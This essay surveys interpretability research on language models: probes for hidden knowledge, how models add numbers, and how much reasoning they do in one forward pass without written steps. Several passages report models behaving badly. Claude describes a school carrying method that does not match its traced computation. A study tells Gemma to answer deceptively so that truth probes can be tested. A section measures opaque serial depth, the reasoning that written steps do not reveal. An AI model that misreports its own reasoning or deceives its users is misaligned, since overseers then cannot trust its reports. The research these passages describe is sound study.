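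The 0.6B model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which the researchers diagnosed as absent knowledge. On paths of two or three moves, the scores were 0.587 and 0.704. The model had therefore worked out little, but a larger share of it was hidden than on the logic questions. The long-path result also shows that probes don't find hidden knowledge everywhere.

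"Absent" only means that this kind of probe can't find the information. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that more flexible probes can sometimes recover structure that a weighted sum misses.

Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write their own conclusions, which is closer to how earlier studies tested for hidden knowledge. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted which conclusions were correct at least as well as probes of the models' hidden states did. For the 4B model, with careful marking, the visible features scored 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone could see in the text. Marking answers by keywords made the test worse, because the marks then partly depended on wording that the probe could read.

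This reproduces the pattern in published probing results without any hidden knowledge, so a study of this kind needs to compare its probe with the visible text. The earlier studies may still have found hidden knowledge.

### How far this explains the factual gap

A misplaced threshold can't explain what Gekhman and colleagues found. K compares answers to the same question, so adding 10 to every answer's score would leave it unchanged. P(True) was also already a kind of margin, because the researchers calculated it from the logits of two tokens, "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and it ranks answers in the same order as the difference between those logits. The probe still did better than P(True). By the three diagnoses, the factual gap looks like concealment.

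The answer letters may have put P(True) at a disadvantage. When Villuri and colleagues asked for "B" if a conclusion followed and "A" if it didn't, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03 with one ordering of the options. The model had separated valid conclusions from invalid ones almost perfectly but attached the wrong letters to them. P(True) can't have been reversed like this on the factual questions, where it was the best external score, but a milder confusion would make the gap look larger. Asking for "yes" or "no" instead would be an easy way to check this.

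The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on 2,000 questions with labelled answers, while the external scores were trained on none. A fairer test would train a second probe on the logits. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) shows why with a toy case. Suppose the right answer is 0 or 1, and the hidden state records which. The logit for 0 is always 0. The logit for 1 is −2 when the answer is 0 and −1 when the answer is 1. The model always outputs 0, so a probe on the hidden state is right every time the model is wrong. A probe on the logit for 1 would do just as well, so the knowledge still reaches the logits even though the model's answer doesn't reflect it.

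They tried this comparison on Pythia-1.4B, a small open model. The prompt assigned a task to each of six names, added distracting text and asked for one name's task. On the 193 test questions that the fully trained model got wrong, a probe on the final hidden state identified the right task 14.0% of the time, and a probe on the logits did so 18.1% of the time. The hidden state had no detectable advantage. The test was weak, with only 20 training examples for each possible answer, and it measured recall of a prompt rather than of facts from training. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for the factual questions.

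Surface cues are less of a worry there than in Villuri's writing task, because the answers were short names, but they could still matter. The probe's right examples were the model's most probable answers, while its wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce messier text. The probe may therefore have learned to prefer tidy names, which could favour the reference answers that the researchers added from a database. Gekhman and colleagues didn't compare the probe with a classifier that saw only the question and answer text. The Volvo example suggests that tidiness isn't the whole explanation, since "BMW" is as tidy as "Volvo Buses".

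I think the evidence so far favours some real hidden knowledge in these three models, though probably less than the 40% gap implies. A firmer conclusion would need those controls.

### Information the network may not use

A probe can read information that the network ignores. Emneby, Yocum and Allen showed this with birth years in Llama-2-7B in *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026). They fitted one probe with no limit on its weights and another with a penalty on large weights. They then took two people, one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's value along the probe's direction with the second's. If the network used that direction, its prediction for the first person should have moved towards the 1980s.

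The unlimited probe fitted its data best, but swapping values along its direction had almost no effect. The error in the predicted decade was 13.7, the same as with no swap. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1.

A formula for the weights explains how this can happen. When the underlying directions are uncorrelated, the unlimited probe gives each one a weight of

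weight = covariance with the birth year / variance

A direction that hardly varies can therefore get a large weight from a tiny, accidental link to the birth year. Dividing a covariance of 0.001 by a variance of 0.0001 gives a weight of 10, while dividing a covariance of 1 by a variance of 4 gives only 0.25. Testing on new people revealed the bad probe in Llama, because the probe's error rose sharply. But in a small network trained on an artificial task, the unlimited probe predicted new data better than the penalised one, even though the network did not use the direction the unlimited probe had found.

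In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in Gemma-2-9B, one of the models in the factual study. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and broke its hidden states into thousands of features. Only about 12% of the features that best matched a truth probe were also among those that most affected the answer. Removing features from this shared group changed up to 27% of answers, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

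Gekhman and colleagues didn't alter any hidden states, so their results don't show whether the network can use the information their probe reads. Ravulapalli and Chadha pushed Pythia-1.4B's hidden states towards the answer their probe favoured, and accuracy rose from 32.3% to 75.3%. Early in training, the same method slightly lowered accuracy. The rise shows that the later layers can respond to such a push, though they may not use that direction without it.

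### Other things a correctness probe can pick up

A probe trained to detect correct answers may instead learn to detect answers the model judges correct, because the two usually overlap. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected right answers that a model rejected when asked about them, and wrong answers that it endorsed. In one example, a model gives 197 as the answer to 14 × 14 and then confirms it. A direction built from correct and incorrect answers often ranked the endorsed mistakes above the rejected right answers. It followed the model's judgement more than the truth, so it couldn't show that the model recognised its own mistakes.

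*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that hidden states mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something from training. A mistake that comes from a strong association in the training text can then look much like a correct memory.

A probe could also use the difficulty of a question as a cue. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. Probes that read another model's hidden states generally did about as well as probes that read the model's own. On factual questions where the two models' results differed, the model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5%, but they gave none in mathematics. K avoids this problem because a question is equally difficult whichever answer the probe is scoring.

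### Facts that come out in the right context

A better prompt may be enough to bring out hidden knowledge. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using only the models' outputs. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the part of the article that came before it. They counted the model as *knowing* the fact only if it could also answer four questions about it, including two that asked for it in reverse. For example, a model might say where Oasis played their first gig but not which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

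GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% without written reasoning. Across the models, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known. The standard for knowledge was stricter, since a model had to pass all four tests for knowledge but only one of two for encoding. Even so, these models had clearly encoded facts that they failed to recall when asked some questions.

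Calderon and colleagues, who include Gekhman, suggest that the knowledge found by earlier probes may be of this kind. If so, it resembles the better moves that Maia-2 plays at a higher rating setting, because an ordinary input can reveal it. (Whether sampling and further training create ability or only bring it out is a separate question.)

Rare facts seem especially hard to get a model to state. Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 2 in *LUMOS*. Its training text is public, so they could check which facts the text contained. For rare facts, they report 84% separability in the hidden states but only 54% success in the answers. The gap is smaller in larger models. The two percentages measure different things, so the 30-point difference doesn't show how much hidden knowledge the model has.

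Similar gaps appear outside factual recall. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, trained probes to read what a user's request required, such as looking something up or changing a booking. The probes got all three parts of the classification right for 92.5% to 94.8% of requests, and the models did substantially worse when asked to give the classification. But the probes were trained on 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw only four examples. Some of the gap may come from unfamiliar labelling rules, such as counting "find a hotel" as a search even when the user intends to book one.

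### Why the gap isn't a comparison with people

These studies all compare a model's hidden knowledge with its own outputs, and none compares it with what people know, so a large gap doesn't mean that a model knows more than a person or reasons better. People also recognise names they can't recall, and Gekhman and colleagues compare their result to having a word on the tip of one's tongue.

A weak model can have a larger gap than a strong one simply because its outputs are worse. In Villuri's logic test, the probe's lead over the margin fell from 0.076 in the 0.6B model to 0.008 in the 8B model, even though the verdict read from the larger model's hidden states was more accurate.

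## How language models add numbers

A model can hold facts it doesn't state and still reason much as people do. To compare its methods with ours, researchers have to trace the model's computation from question to answer. Addition is a convenient test because most people learned the same method at school. To add 36 and 59 on paper, you add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1, and then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

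Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, gets 95 another way. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that the model estimates the size of the sum and works out the last digit at the same time, then combines the two.

### Two paths to 95

Features on the size path respond to the rough size of each number. They activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates one for a sum near 92. Features on the last-digit path respond to a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Together they activate a feature for that pair of endings, which leads to one for sums ending in 5.

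The candidates ending in 5 are 85, 95, 105 and so on, and 95 is the closest to 92. The size estimate can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer. The model doesn't need a separate carrying step, because the estimate already includes the ten that a child would carry.

The feature for the endings 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, the companion paper on methods, explain why a network needs such entries. A feature becomes active when a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. Suppose that a single feature tried to detect every sum equal to 5 directly from the two numbers. If p is the contribution of the first number and q that of the second, then

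[p(1) + q(4)] + [p(2) + q(3)] = [p(1) + q(3)] + [p(2) + q(4)]

If the feature is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The network therefore has to detect particular pairs first and then combine them.

Claude uses the same table entry in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. The feature for 6 and 9 is active just before the model predicts the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the model adds, since a memorised citation wouldn't change this way.

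### How the tracing works and what it misses

A network's own units are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a substitute for the step in each layer that transforms each token's list of numbers separately. The substitute for Haiku has 30 million units, called features, of which about 235 are active on a typical token. Many features have a recognisable meaning. The researchers then calculate how strongly each active feature affects the others and draw the result as a graph. They usually remove about nine-tenths of the features from the graph, which lowers the share of the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

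The substitute's error in reproducing Haiku's computation was 21.7% on a standard measure, and the researchers fill the gap with correction terms that nobody can interpret. A substitute for a smaller model chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The method also copies the original model's attention without explaining it, so it can't show why the model took information from one token rather than another. Lindsey and colleagues say they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

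A graph of the substitute is only a hypothesis about the real model, so the researchers tested it by changing features in Haiku itself. When they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact digits. Suppressing the rough-size features weakened the size path without affecting the last-digit path. The two paths therefore seem to be separate in the real model, even if the graph leaves out much of the detail.

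### Numbers as angles

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how models represent numbers. They gave three open models every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama-3.1-8B 98.0%. In the models' hidden states, each number has a position on a line and on four circles, which take 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps to go round. On a circle with T steps, the number n sits at

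angle = 360° × n / T

On the ten-step circle, only the last digit matters. A 6 is at 216° and a 9 is at 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, and 180° is the position of 5. The full turn drops out, just as the ten does when you write down only the last digit of 15. For 36 + 59, the four circles give:

| Steps in the circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total | Meaning |
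|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360°, or 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, or 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The other circles are useful because neighbouring numbers on the last one are only 3.6° apart, so a slight error turns 95 into 94 or 96. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same problem in a network that uses circles to add. With one circle, the right answer, 13, scores highest, but 12 and 14 also score highly. The two-step circle puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides, which easily rules out both neighbours.

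Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of numbers, and the fit was almost perfect. But when they added numbers by adding their positions on the line, they got the right result less than 20% of the time for answers below 100. GPT-J was right more than 80% of the time on the same range.

To test whether GPT-J uses the circles, they ran it on a sum such as 12 + 59 and replaced its hidden state for 12 with a reconstruction of the hidden state for 36. The reconstruction contained only the line and the four circles, which take nine numbers to describe. They then measured how much this raised the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. The average rise across many such pairs was 7.21 at the best layer, compared with 8.34 for the complete hidden state and 6.13 for a standard nine-number summary of it. Deleting the line and circles from the hidden state did about as much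 damage as deleting all of it.

They couldn't find the step that turns two angles into one. They suspect that the models use a formula from school trigonometry,

cos(a + b) = cos(a) cos(b) − sin(a) sin(b)

but they couldn't isolate it in the network. The evidence was also weaker for Llama, the most accurate of the three, which may use other methods as well.

When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, the number was 10 too low 45.7% of the time and 10 too high 27.9% of the time. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the final logits rise and fall with a period of ten, so answers that are 10 away from the right one also score well. A child who forgets to carry also ends up 10 too low, but forgotten carrying doesn't explain GPT-J's errors, because its answers were no more likely to be 10 too low when the last digits added up to more than ten.

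### A collection of partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues had reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models. They looked at single *neurons*, the units in the step that transforms each token's list, and found that about 200 per layer were enough to explain most of a model's arithmetic. Each seemed to follow a simple rule. For example, one neuron responds to 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. The model answers 158 because many rules each raise that number's logit slightly, so no single rule has to identify it.

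Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a type of rule, and switched off the neurons one type at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems that the rule covered, and generally fell less on other problems. They conclude that the models rely on a "bag of heuristics" rather than on memorised answers or a general algorithm. They defined the types of rule themselves after looking at the neurons, and acknowledge that this may impose human categories on the network.

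The two accounts can describe the same neuron. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 is following a partial rule, but it could also be detecting the 180° position on the ten-step circle. Researchers still dispute whether the rules belong to an organised system. Ameisen and colleagues lean towards the partial-rule account. Almost none of the features they found in Haiku represented the complete answer before the last layers, and some, such as one for numbers that start with 95, don't fit the circles.

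A newer study, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), largely settles the question, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. When asked which month comes six months after August, for example, the model numbers August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and only later converts 14 to February. It does not go round a twelve-step circle of months, as one might expect.

Researchers traced the addition to 28 neurons in one layer, about 0.2% of that layer's total. Switching these off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The same 28 neurons also add months, weekdays and hours. They fall into groups, one for each circle. A single neuron responds to a partial pattern, such as an even number plus an odd one, but the outputs of a group add up to an arrow that points to the right answer on its circle.

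So each neuron looks like a partial rule, but together they look like addition on circles. Many of the 28 neurons also multiply a signal from one number by a signal from the other when they work on dates and times. The trigonometric formula needs such products, though Feucht and colleagues don't show that the neurons implement the formula. Other models may work differently. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models can represent numbers similarly and still differ fundamentally in how they use them.

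Llama often fails on questions such as which month comes twenty months after October. Feucht and colleagues took the internal result from questions it had answered wrongly and inserted it into an ordinary addition problem. In 63% of these tests, the model then output the correct sum, which is 30 in this example. In those cases, it had done the addition but failed to convert the sum to the right month, which here is June.

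### Carrying in longer sums

The school method starts from the right because each column may pass a carry to the next. A language model writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to account for carries from columns it hasn't reached. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how a newer model, Qwen3-4B, does this when adding three ten-digit numbers.

Take the shorter sum 123 + 392 + 136. The digits in the hundreds column add up to 5, those in the tens column to 14 and those in the ones column to 11. The amount passed to the hundreds column is

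14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

The whole part, 1, is the carry, so the answer starts with 6. Wen and colleagues found that Qwen's hidden states vary smoothly with the full quantity, 1.51, rather than just recording the carry. They propose that the model makes a noisy estimate of this quantity and then rounds it down. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 1.02, the model carries a 1 when it shouldn't, and the digit comes out one too high. This fits the errors they saw, which were often off by one and most common when the quantity was close to a whole number.

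Even when the model wrote the wrong digit, probes could often read the right one from its hidden state. Wen and colleagues used probes for the column total and the carry to check the model's digits against each other, which corrected many of its mistakes. This too supports the claim of hidden ability, although the researchers supplied the procedure for combining the information.

### What the model says about its method

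When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it wrote that it had used the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. The researchers traced the answer it had given in that conversation and found the same size and last-digit features as before, so the explanation was wrong.

They point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training shaped the mechanism that adds without any such description. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) adds that a model explains itself in further forward passes after it has answered, and these passes may not use whatever produced the answer. The model's false account of how it adds is a small example of impedance mismatch, since the human description leaves out the network's actual method. However, *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026)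 found that models can report some of their internal states accurately, though not consistently.

People make similar mistakes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes a 2005 experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces and then explained their choice. The experimenters had secretly switched the photographs. Many people didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected.

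Psychologists disagree about how adults add even very small numbers. According to *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, most children over ten say they remember the answer to a sum like 2 + 3. *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving* (Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2016) argues that adults may instead be counting, so quickly that it feels like remembering. Other psychologists defend the memory account, and *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting* (Thevenot and Barrouillet, 2020) replies to them. If people could reliably observe their own mental steps, asking them would have settled this. So Claude's false explanation doesn't set it apart from us. It also doesn't suggest that the hidden method is too advanced to put into words, and researchers have explained much of that method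 in a few paragraphs.

### Different is not the same as better

To show that a mechanism is superior, researchers would have to compare it with people on the same problems, measuring accuracy, the size of problem each can handle, and the time and equipment each uses. None of these studies makes that comparison, but their results don't suggest that the networks have found a better way to add. GPT-J gets about one two-digit sum in five wrong, which would be a poor result for an adult with a pencil. The school method also works for numbers of any length, because it repeats the same step and keeps each carry as a whole number. Qwen estimates the carry, and the estimate can fail whenever the true value is close to a threshold.

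The networks are faster than people, since they can add two small numbers in a single forward pass. The circles are a sensible way to get reliable answers from imprecise parts, but people already use a version of that idea. Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the circles to decimal digits, which repeat every ten or every hundred numbers, and the straight line to a slide rule. A slide rule represents a number as a length, so a small slip changes the answer, while a written digit is readable even in bad handwriting.

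An ordinary computer also adds by an unfamiliar method, since it works in binary. We trust its arithmetic over our own because it is fast and almost never wrong, and we would trust it just as much if it worked in decimal.

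## What a model can work out without writing anything down

A network can add two small numbers in one forward pass. If networks reason better than people, they might also solve much harder problems in one pass. Researchers test this by making a model answer immediately, without written steps, and giving it harder problems until it fails.

### Wide but short

A forward pass does a huge amount of computation, but nearly all of it happens in parallel. GPT-3 uses almost all of its 175 billion parameters for every token. Its layers run one after another, but *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) cites an estimate that one GPT-3 pass contains only about 400 operations in sequence.

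Researchers call this length *serial depth*. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) measures it as the longest path of computation that doesn't pass through something readable, such as a written word. The count restarts at each written word. A model with 400 operations per pass that writes 1,000 tokens can perform 400,000 operations in sequence.

Brains have a similar limit over short periods. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to fire and recover, so a half-second judgement leaves time for roughly a hundred steps in sequence. But a person can think silently for an hour, while a model that isn't allowed to write has to answer when it reaches the last layer.

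### The theoretical limit

Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs, makes the limit more exact. A transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve for inputs of any length, if the circuit is wide enough and its gates can check whether most of their inputs are 1. The class includes adding and multiplying long numbers. Most theorists think, but have not proved, that it excludes following a ball under five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps.

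The limit applies to inputs that keep getting longer. A deep enough network could follow the ball through any given number of swaps, and it could save layers by working in parallel, combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,024 swaps, but 2,048 swaps need an eleventh, and with enough swaps the network runs out of layers.

A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap avoids the problem, because it has only one easy step to do in each pass. With enough written steps, a transformer can in principle carry out any computation whose number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

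The theory doesn't say how many steps a particular model has learned to fit into one pass, and that takes experiments.

### Chains of facts

Answering "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two steps, or *hops*. The model has to recall that Tesla died at 86, then that element 86 is radon. It can't look up both facts in parallel, because it needs Tesla's age to know which element to look up.

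A model can reach the right answer through a shortcut. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025), Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" just because her name often appears near those words. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training text.

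In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni and colleagues (2024) taught models new facts to avoid shortcuts. The models couldn't combine two of these facts without writing, but they could when one of the two came from ordinary training instead. So models can combine facts within a single forward pass, but not reliably.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a larger test from facts that models already know, such as ages at death, atomic numbers and the order in which US states joined the union. He chose questions for which always giving the most common answer would score below 5%. The best scores he found for three models were:

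| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. That drop is steeper than the earlier ones. Gemini kept a little over half of its score when the chain grew from two hops to three, so if mistakes simply piled up at the same rate, it should have got nearly 20% on four. The question types differ between lengths, which makes this a rough comparison, but it looks more like a model running out of layers than one making random slips. (Gemini's figures are also less certain than the others, because Google doesn't let users switch its written reasoning off. Greenblatt had to steer the model away from reasoning and mark as wrong any answer that came with some.)

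Another of his tests separates parallel work from sequential work. The AI researcher Leo Gao predicted in 2023 that models would keep struggling to add numbers such as uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death without writing any steps. The model can recall both numbers at the same time and then add them. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got this question right in all 128 attempts. On a set of similar sums, Opus 4.5 scored 85.7% and Gemini 89.0%. When Greenblatt asked for the element whose atomic number equals the sum, which adds one more lookup at the end, their scores fell to 7.3% and 36.0%.

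Recalling a fact from training seems to use up much of the available depth. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated them, Opus 4.5 answered two- and three-hop questions perfectly and four-hop questions correctly more than 75% of the time.

### Filler that helps

Many of these scores depend on *filler tokens*, text with no bearing on the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Greenblatt inserted them between the question and the answer. They raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two hops and from 18% to 34% on three. Repeating the question several times worked about as well.

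The filler contains no hints, but the network computes hidden states for every filler token, and attention makes those states available when it processes the final token. The model can therefore do more work in parallel, but it has no more layers, and the longest possible chain of steps from question to answer stays the same.

In an earlier test, he gave Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition mathematics problems. It solved 45% of them immediately and 51% with filler. When he repeated each problem five times, it solved about half of those it estimated would take a good school competitor three to four minutes. Older models gained nothing from filler unless developers had trained them to use it.

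### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, does far better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) compares it with the earlier GPT-5.5, without written reasoning, on 37 sets of problems, most of which require a one-token answer.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 64% | 89% |
| Coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
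| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle like sudoku with sums | 3% | 15% |

Filler still helps on some tasks. With 500 filler tokens, Astra's score in competition mathematics rose by another 12 points, but ten filler tokens lowered the score on a numerical strategy test by 14 points.

Researchers put such results on one scale by estimating a *time horizon*. They record or estimate how long each problem takes people, then find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. GPT-5.5's horizon was 3.0 minutes. Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The same team had predicted that horizons might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

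The estimate is shaky because Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, and the collection had too few long problems to show where it fails. Fitting a curve to the real results alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers thought this implausible, so they added ten imaginary sets of problems lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would solve none. That lowered the horizon to about 19 minutes. When a commenter asked what evidence supported the zeros, the reply was that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, which makes success on problems lasting days hard to believe. With three imaginary sets instead of ten, the estimate is around 40 minutes.

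The adjusted curve is also very flat. If *t* is the time a problem takes people and *h* is the horizon, it is roughly

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^0.55)

With a horizon of 19 minutes, Astra would solve about a third of the problems that take people an hour, but it would miss a fifth of those that take a minute and a half. The 19 minutes is an average across subjects. Astra's horizon is about 15 to 25 minutes in competition mathematics, but only a minute or so in chess puzzles and under a minute in KenKen. In sudoku and KenKen, each number you fill in affects what can go elsewhere, which probably makes them hard to solve in a few parallel steps.

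### Longer chains, from much the same depth

A model might do well on published problems because it saw them in training. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, suspected this at first, so he made up his own questions. One starts from a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and then name the element with that atomic number. He then made the city harder and harder to identify, and gave the questions to Astra and to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model:

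| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but "the longest river flowing through Ulm" replaces "the Danube" | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but "the birth city of Albert Einstein" replaces "Ulm" | 20% | 0% |

He puts Astra's limit at about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. He wrote only 24 questions and calls the study unsystematic, but memorised answers can hardly explain the difference.

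Extra depth might let a model work out more without writing anything down. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes recurrent depth, in which a model runs through some of its layers more than once before it produces a token. Raschka, in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, points out that this adds computation in the hidden states just as ordinary extra layers would. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

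Doubling a model's depth could be enough to raise its time horizon from 3 minutes to 19. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* mentions tests on open models in which 1.3 times as many layers went with a doubled time horizon. At that rate, doubling the layers would make the horizon about six times longer. But this relationship is uncertain, nobody outside OpenAI knows how deep GPT-5.5 is, and running the same layers twice may help less than adding new ones.

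Subramani suggests that looping might suit chains of facts especially well. Suppose a model works out in a late layer that the city is Belgrade, but the facts about Belgrade's airport are stored in an earlier one. An ordinary network has already passed that layer, while a looped network goes through it again. OpenAI says Astra is simply more intelligent, but Subramani doesn't regard that as an explanation, since something specific must let the model fit in more steps.

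### What the same model does when it may write

Opus 4.5 solved 45% of the competition problems without writing out any reasoning, and 90.6% when it could write up to 12,000 tokens.

Written reasoning can evidently help a model recall facts as well as combine them in sequence. Google Research's *Thinking to recall* tested mostly single-fact questions, which don't require a chain of steps. With written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3-32B recalled answers that were virtually impossible to get from them without it, even in many attempts. The gap between the two scores therefore overstates how much the limit on sequential steps alone holds a model back.

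Models also write more on problems that take people more effort. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a 2025 study by Andrea Gregor de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues, who gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem. They timed the people and counted the tokens that the models wrote before answering. Within each type, the problems that took people longer also took the models more tokens. The types also ranked in a similar order for both, with arithmetic taking the least time and fewest tokens, and the coloured-grid puzzles known as ARC taking the most.

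If networks had a much better way of reasoning, we might expect some problems that are slow for people to be quick for them. The match between model steps and human times is weak evidence against that. The correlation shows only that models tend to need more steps on problems that take people longer. It would be just as strong if a model needed half as many steps as a person on every problem, or ten times as many. It also doesn't show that models take the same steps as people. De Varda notes that the written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right, and he thinks the real computation probably takes place in some abstract form rather than in language.

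The match may not last, either. Models once used the most tokens on ARC puzzles, but Astra answered 92% of the problems in the first ARC collection without writing anything, at least in a version that asks for very short answers.

### People against the clock

A person who has to answer a hard problem instantly will probably fail too, as MIT News points out. With five seconds and no paper, hardly anyone could solve half of a set of competition problems that normally take 15 minutes. Astra can solve roughly half, so it easily outperforms people who are given the same amount of time.

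Given a little more time, people catch up on some tasks. Subramani guesses that people who know the relevant facts could answer the airport questions that Astra often gets wrong in under two minutes. Few people meet that condition, because few know both whom Belgrade's airport is named after and which element has a given atomic number. Astra knows more facts, but a person who knows the same ones can follow a longer chain of reasoning without writing anything down.

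In one version of the claim that networks reason better than people, a network works through long arguments in a single pass and describes them poorly in words. These limits count against that version, because a model that goes wrong after about five lookups, or can't finish a KenKen puzzle, isn't working through long arguments in a single pass. The limits have been rising quickly, and a much deeper network could raise them further.

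A short pass is much less of a handicap when a problem requires weighing many weak clues at once and few steps depend on the results of earlier ones. A doctor who recognises a disease from a dozen faint signs may not go through them one by one, and a network can compare far more signs, drawn from far more reading, in the same few layers. If a single pass can outdo human judgement, it is most likely to do so on problems of this kind.

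## Predicting laboratory results and planetary orbits

In the late 1500s, the astronomer Tycho Brahe recorded the positions of the planets night after night, but he never found the laws that describe their motion. Johannes Kepler used these records to discover that planets move in ellipses, and his work helped Isaac Newton find the law of gravity.

Yudkowsky and Soares build a thought experiment on this in *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, another of the online resources for their book. They imagine an AI that is trained only on texts written up to 1601 and has to predict each position of Mars that Brahe wrote down. Every couple of years, Mars seems to stop, travel backwards across the sky for a couple of months and then turn round. The better the AI predicts these turns, the lower its loss, so training strengthens any parts of it that can work out how planets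 move, even though Brahe couldn't.

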